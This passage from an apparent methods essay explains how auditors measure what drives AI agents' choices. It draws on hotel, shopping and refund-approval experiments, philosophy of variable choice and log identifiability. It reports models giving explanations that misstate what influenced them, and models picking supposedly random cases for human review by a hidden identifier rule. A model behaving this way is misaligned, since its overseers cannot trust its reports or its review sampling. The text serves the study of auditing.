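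Let p(ℓ, b) be the probability that the agent chooses an option whose attribute has the value ℓ and whose other attributes are b, averaged over the options it competes with. The average effect of ℓ, compared with a reference value ℓ₀, is

Σ w(b) [p(ℓ, b) − p(ℓ₀, b)],

where the sum runs over all combinations b, and w(b) is the share of options in the experiment with that combination. If the researchers randomise each attribute independently, options with ℓ and options with ℓ₀ have the same mix of other attributes. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains, the average effect is then just the difference between how often the agent chooses each kind.

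For example, suppose an agent chooses between two hotels, each with a high or low rating and a high or low price, and all combinations are equally common. It takes the better-rated hotel. If the ratings are equal, it takes the cheaper one, and if the prices are equal too, it chooses at random.

| Hotel | Probability that the agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| High rating, low price | 0.875 |
| High rating, high price | 0.625 |
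| Low rating, low price | 0.375 |
| Low rating, high price | 0.125 |

A high rating raises the probability by 0.5 at either price, so its average effect is 0.5. A low price raises it by 0.25 at either rating, so its average effect is 0.25.

These numbers depend on the mix of hotels as well as on the agent's rule. If 90% of the hotels had high ratings, ties would be more common and price would decide more choices. The average effect of a low price would rise to 0.41, although the agent's rule would not have changed.

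### Hotels and shopping

Baig and colleagues used a conjoint design to audit hotel recommendations. They asked each of twelve models to recommend one of five invented hotels in 3,024 trials, randomising seven attributes of each hotel and the order of the list. The request came from a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who cared about sustainability, in one of nine wordings. The table shows the average effects across all twelve models. A model choosing at random would recommend each hotel 20% of the time.

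| Change to a hotel | Effect on the probability of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 |
| Price of $249 a night instead of $129 | −30.0 |
| Eco-certificate | +11.6 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 |
| Fifth in the list instead of first | −3.7 |
| Part of a chain instead of independent | −1.8 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 |
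| Management responds to reviews | +0.1 |

The data rule out an average effect of more than 1.5 points for management responses. List position had a clear effect, although it contains no information about the hotel. The first hotel had an advantage of 2.9 points over the average of the other four. Adding $120 to the price lowered the probability by 30 points, or 0.25 points per dollar, so being first had about the same effect as a $12 cut in the nightly price.

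The effects behind these averages differed greatly between models. Position had almost no effect on most models' choices, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. The effect of an eco-certificate ranged from 0.2 to 29.9 points.

Baig and colleagues also assigned each hotel one of 40 surnames chosen to be neutral, expecting the names to have no effect. A joint test showed that the names influenced the recommendations, although each name's effect was small. Because the researchers assigned names independently of the other attributes, the names' influence does not bias the effects in the table. Two of the three researchers work for a company in the travel industry, which they disclose.

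Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, ran a similar experiment on shopping agents. The agents saw a mock shop page with eight products in two rows of four, and chose one to buy. The researchers shuffled the products, added tags such as "Sponsored" at random, and randomly changed prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They created 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, and analysed between 3,756 and 3,953 choices for each of three models.

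They fitted the logit formula to these choices, with a separate constant for each product. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient on an "Overall Pick" tag was 1.06, so the tag multiplied the odds of a purchase by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. A product that the model would otherwise buy 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. The tag raises those odds to about 2.9 to 9, which is a purchase rate of about 24%. The next table shows the same calculation for other changes and models, always starting from 10%.

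| Change to a product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Randomisation justifies the claim that the tags changed the choices. The exact percentages also rely on the logit formula, which assumes that a tag multiplies the odds by the same factor for every product. The simple differences that Baig and colleagues report don't depend on that assumption.

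Position mattered far more here than in the hotel audit. Claude Sonnet 4 bought a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third and fourth. Position effects persisted when the agents received the products as a plain text list, so page layout can't be the whole explanation. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show why the effects differ in size.

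### Past cases and selected evidence

Agents also read material that other software selects for them, such as records of similar cases. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that approve or deny refund, warranty and insurance requests, given a written policy and three past cases.

A past case contains both facts and a decision, and in ordinary records the two are correlated because staff mostly approve the cases that deserve it. To separate them, the researchers wrote near-copies of each request, three with facts that called for approval and three with facts that called for denial. They showed each set of three with every case marked as approved, with every case marked as denied, and with no decisions.

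The researchers needed requests that the model approved sometimes but not always, because a model that always approves a request can't approve it more often. From 310 candidates, they kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in 25% to 75% of four trial decisions. Four decisions give only a rough estimate of the approval rate, and over 34 further decisions per request, only 24 of the 65 stayed within that range. The recorded decisions had similar effects on those 24 requests and the other 41.

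The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the requests, with 390 decisions behind each number. Without any past cases, it approved 51.5%.

| Decisions shown on the past cases | Facts call for approval | Facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded decisions from denied to approved raised the approval rate by 33.6 points in one column and 44.6 in the other, an average of 39.1. But with no decisions shown, the approval rate was about 24 points lower when the facts of the past cases warranted approval than when they warranted denial.

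Both effects would have been invisible in records where each decision matched the facts. An auditor with only those records would compare 40.0% with 32.1% and conclude that past cases make a difference of about 8 percentage points.

In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six decisions when it saw no past cases. It approved the refund in none of six after reading past cases, shown without their outcomes, in which guests had no hot water at all, no running water or a cancelled stay. In one of its stated reasons, DeepSeek called the guest's problem "a minor inconvenience".

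The researchers repeated the experiment on three Claude and three GPT models. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also moved toward the recorded decisions, by 11 to 36 points. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra showed no detectable average effect, and GPT-6.1 Sol moved 7.9 points away from the recorded decisions with one of two sets of near-copies. The facts lowered approvals in all six models, by 13 to 41 points.

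*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) tested whether the selection of documents an agent reads affects its decisions. The documents were short, machine-written posts for or against working in an office. After reading some of them, the agent made decisions about company policy, such as where to hire. Each decision scored 0 for the office-centred option, 1 for a mixed one and 2 for the remote one. The effect of the selection is the average score after office-leaning posts minus the average after remote-leaning ones, so a negative number means the agent moved towards what it read.

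In one control experiment, Llama 3.2-3B, a small model, read 50 posts from a common pool. It recommended remote work in all 50 runs with mostly remote-leaning posts, but a mixed policy in 34 of 50 runs with mostly office-leaning posts, an effect of −0.68. Rearranging the same 50 posts had an effect of −0.06, which was not statistically significant. Another small model, Gemma 4-e4b, recommended the mixed policy in all 300 runs.

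Usman then tested whether the effect measured with five posts per side could predict the effect of 45 different posts. Three models not used to develop the method each made six decisions, giving 18 combinations of model and task. The five-post effect predicted the 45-post effect with an average error of 0.167, compared with 0.436 for predicting no effect. It also predicted the correct direction in 12 of the 13 combinations where the 45-post effect was at least 0.2.

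Counting a combination as sensitive if five posts had an effect of at least 0.2 produced no false alarms but missed four of the 13 sensitive combinations. In one of those four, the effect was 0.05 with five posts, but with 45 posts the model moved 0.35 away from the posts' viewpoint. A small effect in the five-post test is therefore weak evidence that an agent is insensitive.

Usman also tested three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent. The short test again ranked the combinations well, but the 45-post effects were mostly close to zero. The largest was −0.40, and none was significant after correcting for the number of tests. With 20 pairs of runs per combination, the experiment could have missed moderate effects. All of Usman's results concern one topic. Updating on relevant evidence is also not in itself a fault.

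### Effects that cancel out

An agent can use an attribute even if the attribute's average effect is zero. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) explains that interactions between attributes, or between attributes and the people choosing, can mask effects. For example, the earlier agent escalates high-amount tickets from businesses and low-amount tickets from private customers. If half the tickets came from each group, randomising the amount would show no average effect because the opposite effects would cancel out.

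Splitting the results by account type would reveal the pattern. Baig and colleagues found a milder case when they split their results by traveller. When the request came from the couple, belonging to a chain counted against a hotel as much as an extra $16.50 a night, but it had no detectable effect for the business traveller. But an auditor can only split results by features they have recorded.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the near-zero result for Claude Opus 5.5 may be due to opposite effects on different requests cancelling out. With one set of near-copies, marking the past cases as approved instead of denied raised the model's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20. This is weak evidence because there were only six decisions per request under each marking. If a model approved a request half the time whatever the marking, two sets of six decisions would still give different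 approval rates 77% of the time. A hundred decisions per request under each marking would reduce the standard error of the difference to about seven percentage points, enough to identify requests with large effects.

A small average can also come from large effects in a few situations. Baig and colleagues gave eleven of the models the same 108 sets of hotels five times each, and eight of those models chose the same hotel in all five repeats of every set. If a model that consistent has an average position effect of four points, position must change its choice in some sets and make no difference in the rest, rather than slightly change the odds in every set.

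### Unrealistic combinations

Randomising attributes independently produces combinations that rarely occur in practice, such as an excellent hotel at the lowest price. An agent might treat such a hotel as suspicious or the exercise as a test. Baig and colleagues partly checked whether these combinations affected their results by leaving out trials in which one hotel was clearly better or worse than the rest. The rating and price effects changed by only about 2.4 points. The hotels in the experiment also lacked the photographs and written reviews that an agent might see on a real site.

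In the past-case experiment, half the marked cases carried a decision that contradicted their facts. The approval rates give a rough check on whether this mattered. Compared with showing no decisions, marking the cases as denied lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 26 percentage points when denial matched the facts and by 28 when it didn't. Marking them as approved raised the rate by 5 points when approval matched the facts and by 18 when it didn't. The effect of recorded denials therefore seems to hold for realistic records, but the experiment may exaggerate the effect of recorded approvals.

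The effect of the recorded decisions also depended on how closely the past cases resembled the request. When the researchers instead used near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect fell from 39.6 points to a statistically nonsignificant 6.3. When a keyword search picked the most similar cases from a store that contained no near-copies of the request, the effect was 25.1 points. A company with few similar cases in its records would probably see an effect smaller than 39.6 points.

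### Different prompts and model versions

Rewording a request seems to matter little. Across the nine wordings in the hotel audit, the standard deviation of each effect was at most 1.5 points. Instructions about how to decide can matter more. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong, and that the written criteria decide, reduced the effect of past decisions from 39.0 to 21.8 points. A more direct instruction not to rely on past decisions reduced it only to 29.1. Telling the shopping agents to ignore position made little difference, but telling them to prioritise price as well made them much more sensitive to price.

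A new model version can reverse an effect. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row of the shop page to favouring the top row. An estimate therefore applies only to the model version tested, and an auditor has to repeat the experiment after each update.

### Effects that depend on inference

Randomising an attribute measures its total effect on the agent's choices, including any effect that comes from what the agent infers from it. The "Overall Pick" tag may have increased sales because the models took it as evidence of quality. In the hotel audit, a high rating helped more when it came from many reviews, which is consistent with the models treating the number of reviews as a sign of the rating's reliability.

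The same question arises with job applicants' names, which an employer might take as a sign of social class, though Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers do this. An auditor can test whether an AI agent makes such an inference by adding the inferred information to the input. If a product's tag matters only because it suggests quality, its effect should shrink when the agent also reads a trustworthy quality report on every product.

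Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of the facts. The model may compare the request with deserving cases and detect what the request lacks, or the deserving cases may raise the model's standard for approval. These explanations might predict different results for requests that people thought deserved approval and requests they thought deserved denial. The effect was about 25 points in both groups, so it remains unclear which explanation is right.

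### Measured effects and stated reasons

Most language-model agents will explain a choice if asked, and researchers can check the explanation against the results of randomised experiments. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that it cites the concepts with large effects on the answer and leaves out those with negligible effects.

By this standard, explanations are informative but unreliable. In the hotel audit, how often a model mentioned an attribute correlated with how much that attribute mattered, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.85 across models. No model mentioned list position in more than 0.7% of its explanations. One model mentioned chain or brand in 55% of its explanations, although this attribute accounted for only 2% of the measured influence across all models.

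Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models to match clients with financial advisers and to name the three client details that had mattered most. They then changed one detail at a time and recorded how often the choice changed. In 57.6% of cases, at least one unnamed detail had more effect than one of the named ones. That figure probably overstates the problem, because it compares the most influential of 15 unnamed details with the least influential of the three named ones, and each estimate comes from only three runs.

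Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between two options, such as drugs, that differed on four attributes. They fitted a logit model to each language model's earlier choices. The logit model predicted 80% of new choices, but the attribute it identified as most important matched the one the language model named only 61% of the time. In some mismatches, the two attributes were close in importance. In 314 mismatches, the researchers deleted each attribute in turn. Deleting the one identified from behaviour changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the one the language model named.

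Training can make self-reports more accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices that followed randomly generated preferences, such as a liking for low ceilings. The training examples never stated these preferences, and the models could not have guessed them from what people usually want because they were random. The models' reports of how they weighed each attribute correlated at about 0.5 with the weights estimated from their choices, while the untrained models' reports showed almost no correlation. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlation rose to about 0.75 for preferences that those examples had not covered.

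*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that when models explain an answer by proposing an edit that would change it, larger models also succeed more often.

An auditor can test any proposed explanation by making the edit it implies. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this process, using one model to investigate unexpected behaviour in another. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a line of code that produced random numbers. The investigating model proposed that the parameter names "max" and "min" were causing the error. Renaming them "a" and "b" left the calculation unchanged and reduced the errors to 1 in 30.

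## What does the auditor's list of features rule out in advance?

A randomised experiment can measure the influence of a feature only if someone thought to include it. Baig and colleagues learned that invented surnames affected hotel recommendations because they had recorded the surnames, even though they expected no effect. An auditor's feature vocabulary, the list of features they use to describe situations, therefore rules out some findings before they collect any data.

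### Averages within a cell

A cell is a set of histories that the vocabulary describes identically. However many records the auditor collects, the logs can reveal only the average of the policy over each cell c:

π̄(a | c) = Σ P(h | c) π(a | h),

where the sum runs over the histories h in the cell and P(h | c) is the share of the cell that each one makes up. Suppose half the high-amount tickets mention a lawyer. The support agent escalates those with probability 0.95 and the other high-amount tickets with probability 0.05. An auditor who records only the amount will see an escalation rate of 0.5 and may conclude that the agent is tossing a coin, although it is close to certain about every ticket.

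For a yes-or-no action with average probability p̄ in the cell, the variance has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of π(1 − π) + variance of π.

The average of π(1 − π) measures how random the agent is on a given history, and the variance of π measures how much its probabilities differ between histories. In the example, 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025, so the missing feature accounts for 81% of what looks like noise. Logs that contain each history once are enough to estimate only the total, but an auditor who can run replicates can separate the two parts, as the next section explains.

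The average also depends on which tickets arrive. If the share of tickets that mention a lawyer rises from 50% to 80%, the escalation rate rises from 0.5 to 0.77, and the auditor might think someone had changed the agent.

An average near 0 or 1 leaves less room for hidden differences. If the agent escalates 2% of the tickets in a cell, it can have an escalation probability of 0.5 or more on at most 4% of them. But it could still be choosing that 2% by a fixed rule.

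### Credit to the wrong feature

Leaving out a variable can also distort what the auditor learns about the recorded ones. Suppose the escalation probability is 0.2, plus 0.1 if the amount is high, plus 0.5 if the ticket comes from a business. Businesses send 80% of the high-amount tickets and 20% of the low-amount ones. An auditor who records only the amount will find escalation rates of 0.7 and 0.3. The difference is

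0.4 = 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2),

so three quarters of the apparent effect of the amount really comes from the account type. The error can even reverse the sign. If a business account lowered the probability by 0.5 instead of raising it, the difference would be 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and high amounts would seem to make escalation less likely.

For linear models, the computer scientist Judea Pearl gives a formula that corrects the error. Let y be the action, x the amount and z the account type. Write β_yx for the slope from a regression of y on x alone, and likewise for the other pairs. The slope of y on x with z held fixed is

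β_yx·z = (β_yx − β_yz β_zx) / (1 − β_zx² σ_x² / σ_z²),

where σ_x² and σ_z² are the variances of x and z. If high and low amounts are equally common, this gives (0.4 − 0.56 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.1, which is correct. But the auditor can't calculate 0.56 or 0.6 without knowing the account type. Randomising the amount would also give 0.1, but the auditor would still learn nothing about the account type.

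### Coarse features and restrictive formulas

A feature can be on the list and still be too coarse. Spirtes gives the example of cholesterol in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. Researchers once thought that high cholesterol caused heart attacks, then discovered that LDL cholesterol causes them and HDL cholesterol prevents them. Total cholesterol is the sum of the two, so raising it has no single effect. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* points out that this ambiguity remains even if no hidden cause distorts the comparison.

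The same problem could arise if the support auditor records the number of earlier complaints. Suppose each complaint about billing raises the escalation probability by 0.3 and each complaint about delivery lowers it by 0.1. An auditor who adds one complaint to randomly chosen tickets will measure an effect of 0.3, −0.1 or something in between, depending on which complaints they write. Spirtes warns that a randomised experiment does not reveal this kind of problem.

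The auditor may also record the right features but fit a formula that can't express the agent's rule. An additive regression gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. The agent described earlier escalates high-amount tickets from businesses and low-amount tickets from private customers. If all four kinds of ticket are equally common, the best additive rule predicts a 0.5 probability of escalation for every ticket and gives both features a weight of zero, although together they determine every decision. Pearl notes the same limit in linear models, where the effect of one variable can't depend on the level of another. An auditor can allow for every combination of features, but their number soon becomes unmanageable.

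### Requests chosen by their identifiers

In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found that language models relied on a feature few auditors would list. They told the models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, chosen "at random, independently of their content". Each request had a one-sentence summary and usually an identifier, such as a string of 32 digits and letters. Such a string represents a whole number below 2¹²⁸, so dividing it by 2¹²⁸ gives a value between 0 and 1.

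An earlier screening test had suggested two rules. Under the threshold rule, the model selects a request if the identifier's value is below the target rate, so below 0.01 for a target of 1%. Under the divisibility rule, it selects a request if the number is divisible by one over the target rate, which is 100 here.

The researchers first separated these rules in a different task. Each agent in a group chose whether to participate, and the group had a target participation rate, such as a third. The prompt contained a random identifier but did not ask for random choices. The researchers picked 64 identifiers so that the two rules agreed on half of them when the target was a third. They measured each rule's effect as the participation rate when the rule called for participation minus the rate when it did not, averaged over four targets.

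| Model, with reasoning turned on | Effect of threshold rule | Effect of divisibility rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low setting) | 0.68 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Claude Sonnet 5 followed the divisibility rule mainly when the target was a third, where the effect was 0.50. With reasoning turned off, the three models tested followed neither rule. The rules describe the models' choices and may not match the models' internal calculations.

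The researchers then gave four of the models the review task, with half of the random identifiers chosen to have values below 1%. The models selected 78 requests in 2,304 answers, and every selection fitted one of the two rules. When the requests had no identifiers, the models selected none in 384 answers.

In the main test, GPT-6 Sol received 1,008 new requests with ordinary random identifiers. It selected 17 of the 18 whose identifiers had values below 1%, and none of the other 990. Whether the value was below 1% accounts for 94% of the variance in the model's decisions. An auditor who recorded everything except the identifier would have seen a selection rate of 1.7%, with no obvious pattern. In an earlier batch the rate was 0.89%, which is closer to the target.

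For GPT-6 Sol, the identifier's value served as u, the hidden number that can make a fixed rule look random. Anyone could read this value on the request.

Even an auditor who recorded that value could miss its importance by fitting the wrong formula. If a model followed the threshold rule exactly with a 1% target, the best-fitting straight line would explain only about 3% of the variance in its selections.

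The other models rarely selected ordinary requests. In the earlier batch of 1,008, GPT-6 Luna selected four, Claude Sonnet 5 two and Gemini 3.8 Flash none. Only GPT-6 Sol therefore provides evidence that a model can select close to 1% of requests by a nearly fixed rule.

The rest of the input affects whether a model uses the identifier. When the researchers added a field containing a random number without explaining its purpose, the four models based their decisions on that number in 383 of 384 answers. When the researchers instead told the models not to use the identifier or any other field, the models selected nothing.

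### Labels, formats and failed predictions

Ezaki and colleagues found that the identifier had less influence in the participation task when they renamed its field from "agent_id" to "record_id". The effect of the threshold rule fell from 0.84 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Sol and from 0.94 to 0.25 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A vocabulary that included the identifier's value but not the field's name would put both versions in the same cell and average over them.

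An identifier's format can matter too. Some identifiers begin with the time of their creation, so their values rise slowly. In September 2026, those values were about 0.64% of the maximum, below a target of 1% but above one of 0.5%. In the review task, GPT-6 Sol selected 37 of 48 requests with such identifiers when the target was 1%, and none when it was 0.5%. But when the researchers wrote the same identifiers with hyphens, it selected none at either target.

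Identifiers like these can also lead an auditor to attribute a model's behaviour to the wrong feature. One version of the participation task varied the identifier's creation date and used targets from 1/220 to 1/120. GPT-6 Sol participated in 95% of cases where the identifier's value was below the target and 0.5% of cases where it was above. With a target of 1/145, it therefore participated when the identifier dated from 2016 or 2026 but not from 2036. An auditor who recorded the dates but not the identifiers would conclude that the model was responding to the date.

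The researchers wrote down 89 predictions before collecting the relevant data, and 21 of them failed. They expected the threshold rule to hold when the target was one half, but its effect was smaller than predicted in all four model settings that otherwise followed the rule. They also expected GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash to select many requests with hyphenated, time-based identifiers, and neither selected any. The predictions overlap, so 21 out of 89 is not a meaningful failure rate. But the failures show that an auditor can find an important feature and still be wrong about how the agent will use it in a new setting.

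Adding features after looking at the data can suggest rules that new data don't confirm. In the earlier batch, GPT-6 Sol selected 4 of 13 requests whose identifiers had unusually low final digits, so the researchers suspected a second rule. When they tested 48 new requests of that kind, the model selected only 3, too few to confirm the rule.

An identifier is easy to describe once someone thinks of it, but an agent may also respond to variables that the auditor has no words for. In separate tests without identifiers, GPT-6 Sol's choices depended on Japanese subject lines about stationery, which had nothing to do with the task. The researchers used earlier answers to derive a rule that divided the subject lines into two groups, and the groups' participation rates differed by 43 percentage points. English subject lines showed no such difference. An auditor who recorded the topic of each subject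 line would have put all the Japanese ones in one cell.

### When coarse logs are enough

An incomplete list of features can still answer some questions. Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, works out which ones, using the example of two customers whose agents book the same hotel, one for quiet and the other to be near a meeting. The bookings look identical, so the booking site can't tell from them whether customers would gain more from soundproofing or from better transport.

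Suppose there are several kinds of customer, in unknown shares p. Each column of a matrix A gives the probability of each possible log entry for one kind of customer. Unlimited logs would give the frequencies of the entries, q = Ap. Let d list how much more each kind of customer would gain from one improvement than from the other. The goal is to find the average difference, d · p.

Under Gupta's row-space condition, the site can answer this question from the logs, whatever frequencies they contain, if and only if d is a weighted sum of the rows of A. If it is, with weights v, then d · p = v · q, which the site can calculate from the logs. If it isn't, some change in the shares alters d · p but leaves every frequency in the logs the same.

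In Gupta's example, both kinds of customer produce one log entry with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. The rows of A are therefore (0.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2), and every weighted sum of them has two equal entries. The first kind of customer loses 0.3 from the change and the second gains 0.5, so d is (−0.3, 0.5), which is not such a sum. The average could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5, depending on the share of each kind of customer, and an auditor could not tell whether it is positive by collecting more logs of the same type.

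The same algebra applies to an auditor who knows how common each kind of ticket is but not how the agent treats it. Suppose again that businesses send 80% of the high-amount tickets and 20% of the low-amount ones. Let x₁ and x₂ be the escalation probabilities for high-amount tickets from businesses and private customers, and x₃ and x₄ those for low-amount tickets. The auditor records only the amount and sees two averages:

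0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ = 0.8 and 0.2x₃ + 0.8x₄ = 0.2.

These two averages are enough to predict the overall escalation rate if 60% of tickets had high amounts and the mix of accounts at each amount stayed the same. The rate would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. But they do not determine the effect of account type on high-amount tickets, x₁ − x₂, because no weighted sum of the two averages equals it. If x₂ is 1, x₁ must be 0.75, and if x₂ is 0, x₁ must be 1, so the effect could be anywhere from −0.25 to 1.

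Some results can determine more than the condition guarantees. For example, if the agent escalated every high-amount ticket, x₁ and x₂ would both have to be 1, so the account type would make no difference at that amount.

Gupta also proves that merging log entries into broader categories never narrows the range of possible answers. The range may stay the same if the question doesn't depend on the lost distinctions, so an auditor can safely simplify the records for one question but leave them too coarse to answer another.

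Even when the condition is met, a realistic number of log entries may not give a useful answer. In one set of simulations, different kinds of customer produced almost the same log entries. Unlimited data would have given an exact answer, but Gupta's method could not determine even its sign from 5,120 log entries, plus 2,560 more for each kind of customer to estimate A.

Gupta also tested GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano on invented customers with known preferences. In nine comparisons for each model, logs of the product type the model chose were never enough to tell which improvement was better. When the models instead reported each customer's top priority, the same number of records was enough in three of the nine. With a simple program that read the preferences directly from the input, it was enough in seven. The experiment does not separate the effect of missing information from that of small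 samples, but it shows how much recording one relevant field can help.

### Are some vocabularies better than others?

An auditor who wants a better list of features needs a standard for judging it. Philosophers disagree about whether any such standard is independent of people's habits and purposes. The best-known challenge to that independence comes from Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue". In the version in *Crash course naturalness*, an object is grue if it is green and first observed before the year 3000, or blue and not first observed before then. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first seen from 3000 onwards.

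The date in the definition of "grue" isn't enough reason to reject it, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* adds that some respectable concepts refer to a time, such as occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang.

An AI agent could follow a rule that looks as contrived as "grue" when described in terms of dates but is a single threshold on an identifier's value. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that identifiers based on creation time will stay below 1% of the maximum until about 2059. An agent that strictly followed the threshold rule with a 1% target would select every request with such an identifier until then and none afterwards, but logs from 2026 would contain no sign of the change.

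Goodman's answer was to trust words that people have already used in many successful predictions, which he called entrenched. Kahane argues in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) that this does not solve the problem. Auditors have another reason to doubt it, because features such as age and account type have proved useful for predicting what people do, but language models may respond to different things.

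Other philosophers hold that some properties are natural, or "carve nature at its joints", and that "green" is closer to being natural than "grue". Rice (2024) objects in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* that this view gives working scientists little help, because it relies on philosophers' intuitions or on a final physics that nobody has.

*Counterfactuals and Grue* looks for the difference between "green" and "grue" in what would happen under other conditions. The two definitions may be symmetrical, but whether an emerald would have had another colour if someone had found it later is a question of fact. An auditor can often check this kind of fact about an agent by changing the date in the input and seeing whether the agent's choice changes.

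However, these checks don't single out one correct vocabulary. Spirtes considers two unconnected particles with positions P₁ and P₂, and defines C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂. C and D determine the positions, so both pairs describe the system completely. But moving one particle changes both C and D, while changing C alone requires moving both particles. Whether a change affects one variable or both therefore depends on the vocabulary. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends this result to linear causal models in general.

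A support ticket can raise the same difficulty. Suppose a customer paid $100 and wants $40 back, for a final cost of $60. An auditor who raises the refund to $50 can either keep the price at $100, which lowers the final cost to $50, or keep the final cost at $60, which raises the price to $110. If the agent responds only to the final cost, the auditor will correctly find that the refund matters when the price is held fixed and that it doesn't when the final cost is held fixed, though both findings describe the same policy.

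The agent's behaviour limits which vocabularies the auditor can use accurately, because it determines which histories can safely share a cell. In the review task, for example, a vocabulary that puts high and low identifiers in one cell misdescribes GPT-6 Sol. But many vocabularies avoid such mistakes, including one that lists the full text of every history and is useless in practice, so the auditor still needs a way to choose among them.

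Spirtes suggests that the "wrong" variables make causes harder to infer. For example, if the positions of the two particles are independent and equally variable, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, propose a way to detect some badly defined variables from the data.

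The philosopher James Woodward judges variables by how well they serve a purpose, in this case causal explanation. Rice lists seven of his criteria, including that a good variable can be changed in a clear way and independently of other variables, has unambiguous effects, and has nearly deterministic relationships that remain stable when circumstances change. The number of complaints does badly because its effect depends on the kind of complaint. The value of a random identifier does well on most of these criteria because it is easy to edit, is unrelated to the rest of the request, and almost completely determines GPT-6 Sol's selections. But its effect is less stable, since changing a label or adding hyphens can weaken or remove it.

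Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that an earlier version of Woodward's account put too few constraints on variables. As a result, it either could not favour high-level explanations or favoured ones that were too abstract. An auditor's feature would be too abstract in this way if it were defined as "the kind of request this agent selects". It would predict the agent's choices perfectly without explaining them.

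Woodward's criteria also apply only to variables that someone has proposed. An auditor could instead group similar tickets and let the groups define the features, but this can miss some features. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried a similar method to recover qualities such as colours from only a record of which experiences were partly alike. Goodman found a flaw, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates with coloured bars. If every bar with some green also has some black, Carnap's method finds the group of bars that contain black but not the smaller group that contain green. Similarly, if every ticket that mentions a lawyer also has a high amount, grouping tickets this way would not produce "mentions a lawyer" as a feature.

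Rice argues that, in practice, the available measurements, data and methods largely decide which variables scientists use. Scientists should therefore claim only that their variables are the best of those they could have used. The support auditor can often choose only from the columns in the company's database. The auditor can say that the amount predicts escalation better than any other column, but the company may never have recorded the feature that affects the agent's behaviour most.

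## Can an auditor detect and find a missing feature?

An auditor can often show that a feature is missing from the list without knowing what it is. Naming it is much harder.

### Running the same ticket twice

In the earlier cell of high-amount tickets, half the tickets mention a lawyer. The agent escalates those with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.05, so its overall escalation rate is 50%, as if it tossed a coin for each ticket. To check whether every ticket has a 50% chance of escalation, the auditor can draw tickets from the cell at random and run the agent twice on each.

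If a ticket's escalation probability is π, both runs escalate it with probability π² and both close it with probability (1 − π)². Whether π is 0.95 or 0.05, the runs therefore agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If π were 0.5 for every ticket, they would agree half the time. With 100 tickets, the standard error of the agreement rate is at most five percentage points, so the auditor can easily tell these cases apart.

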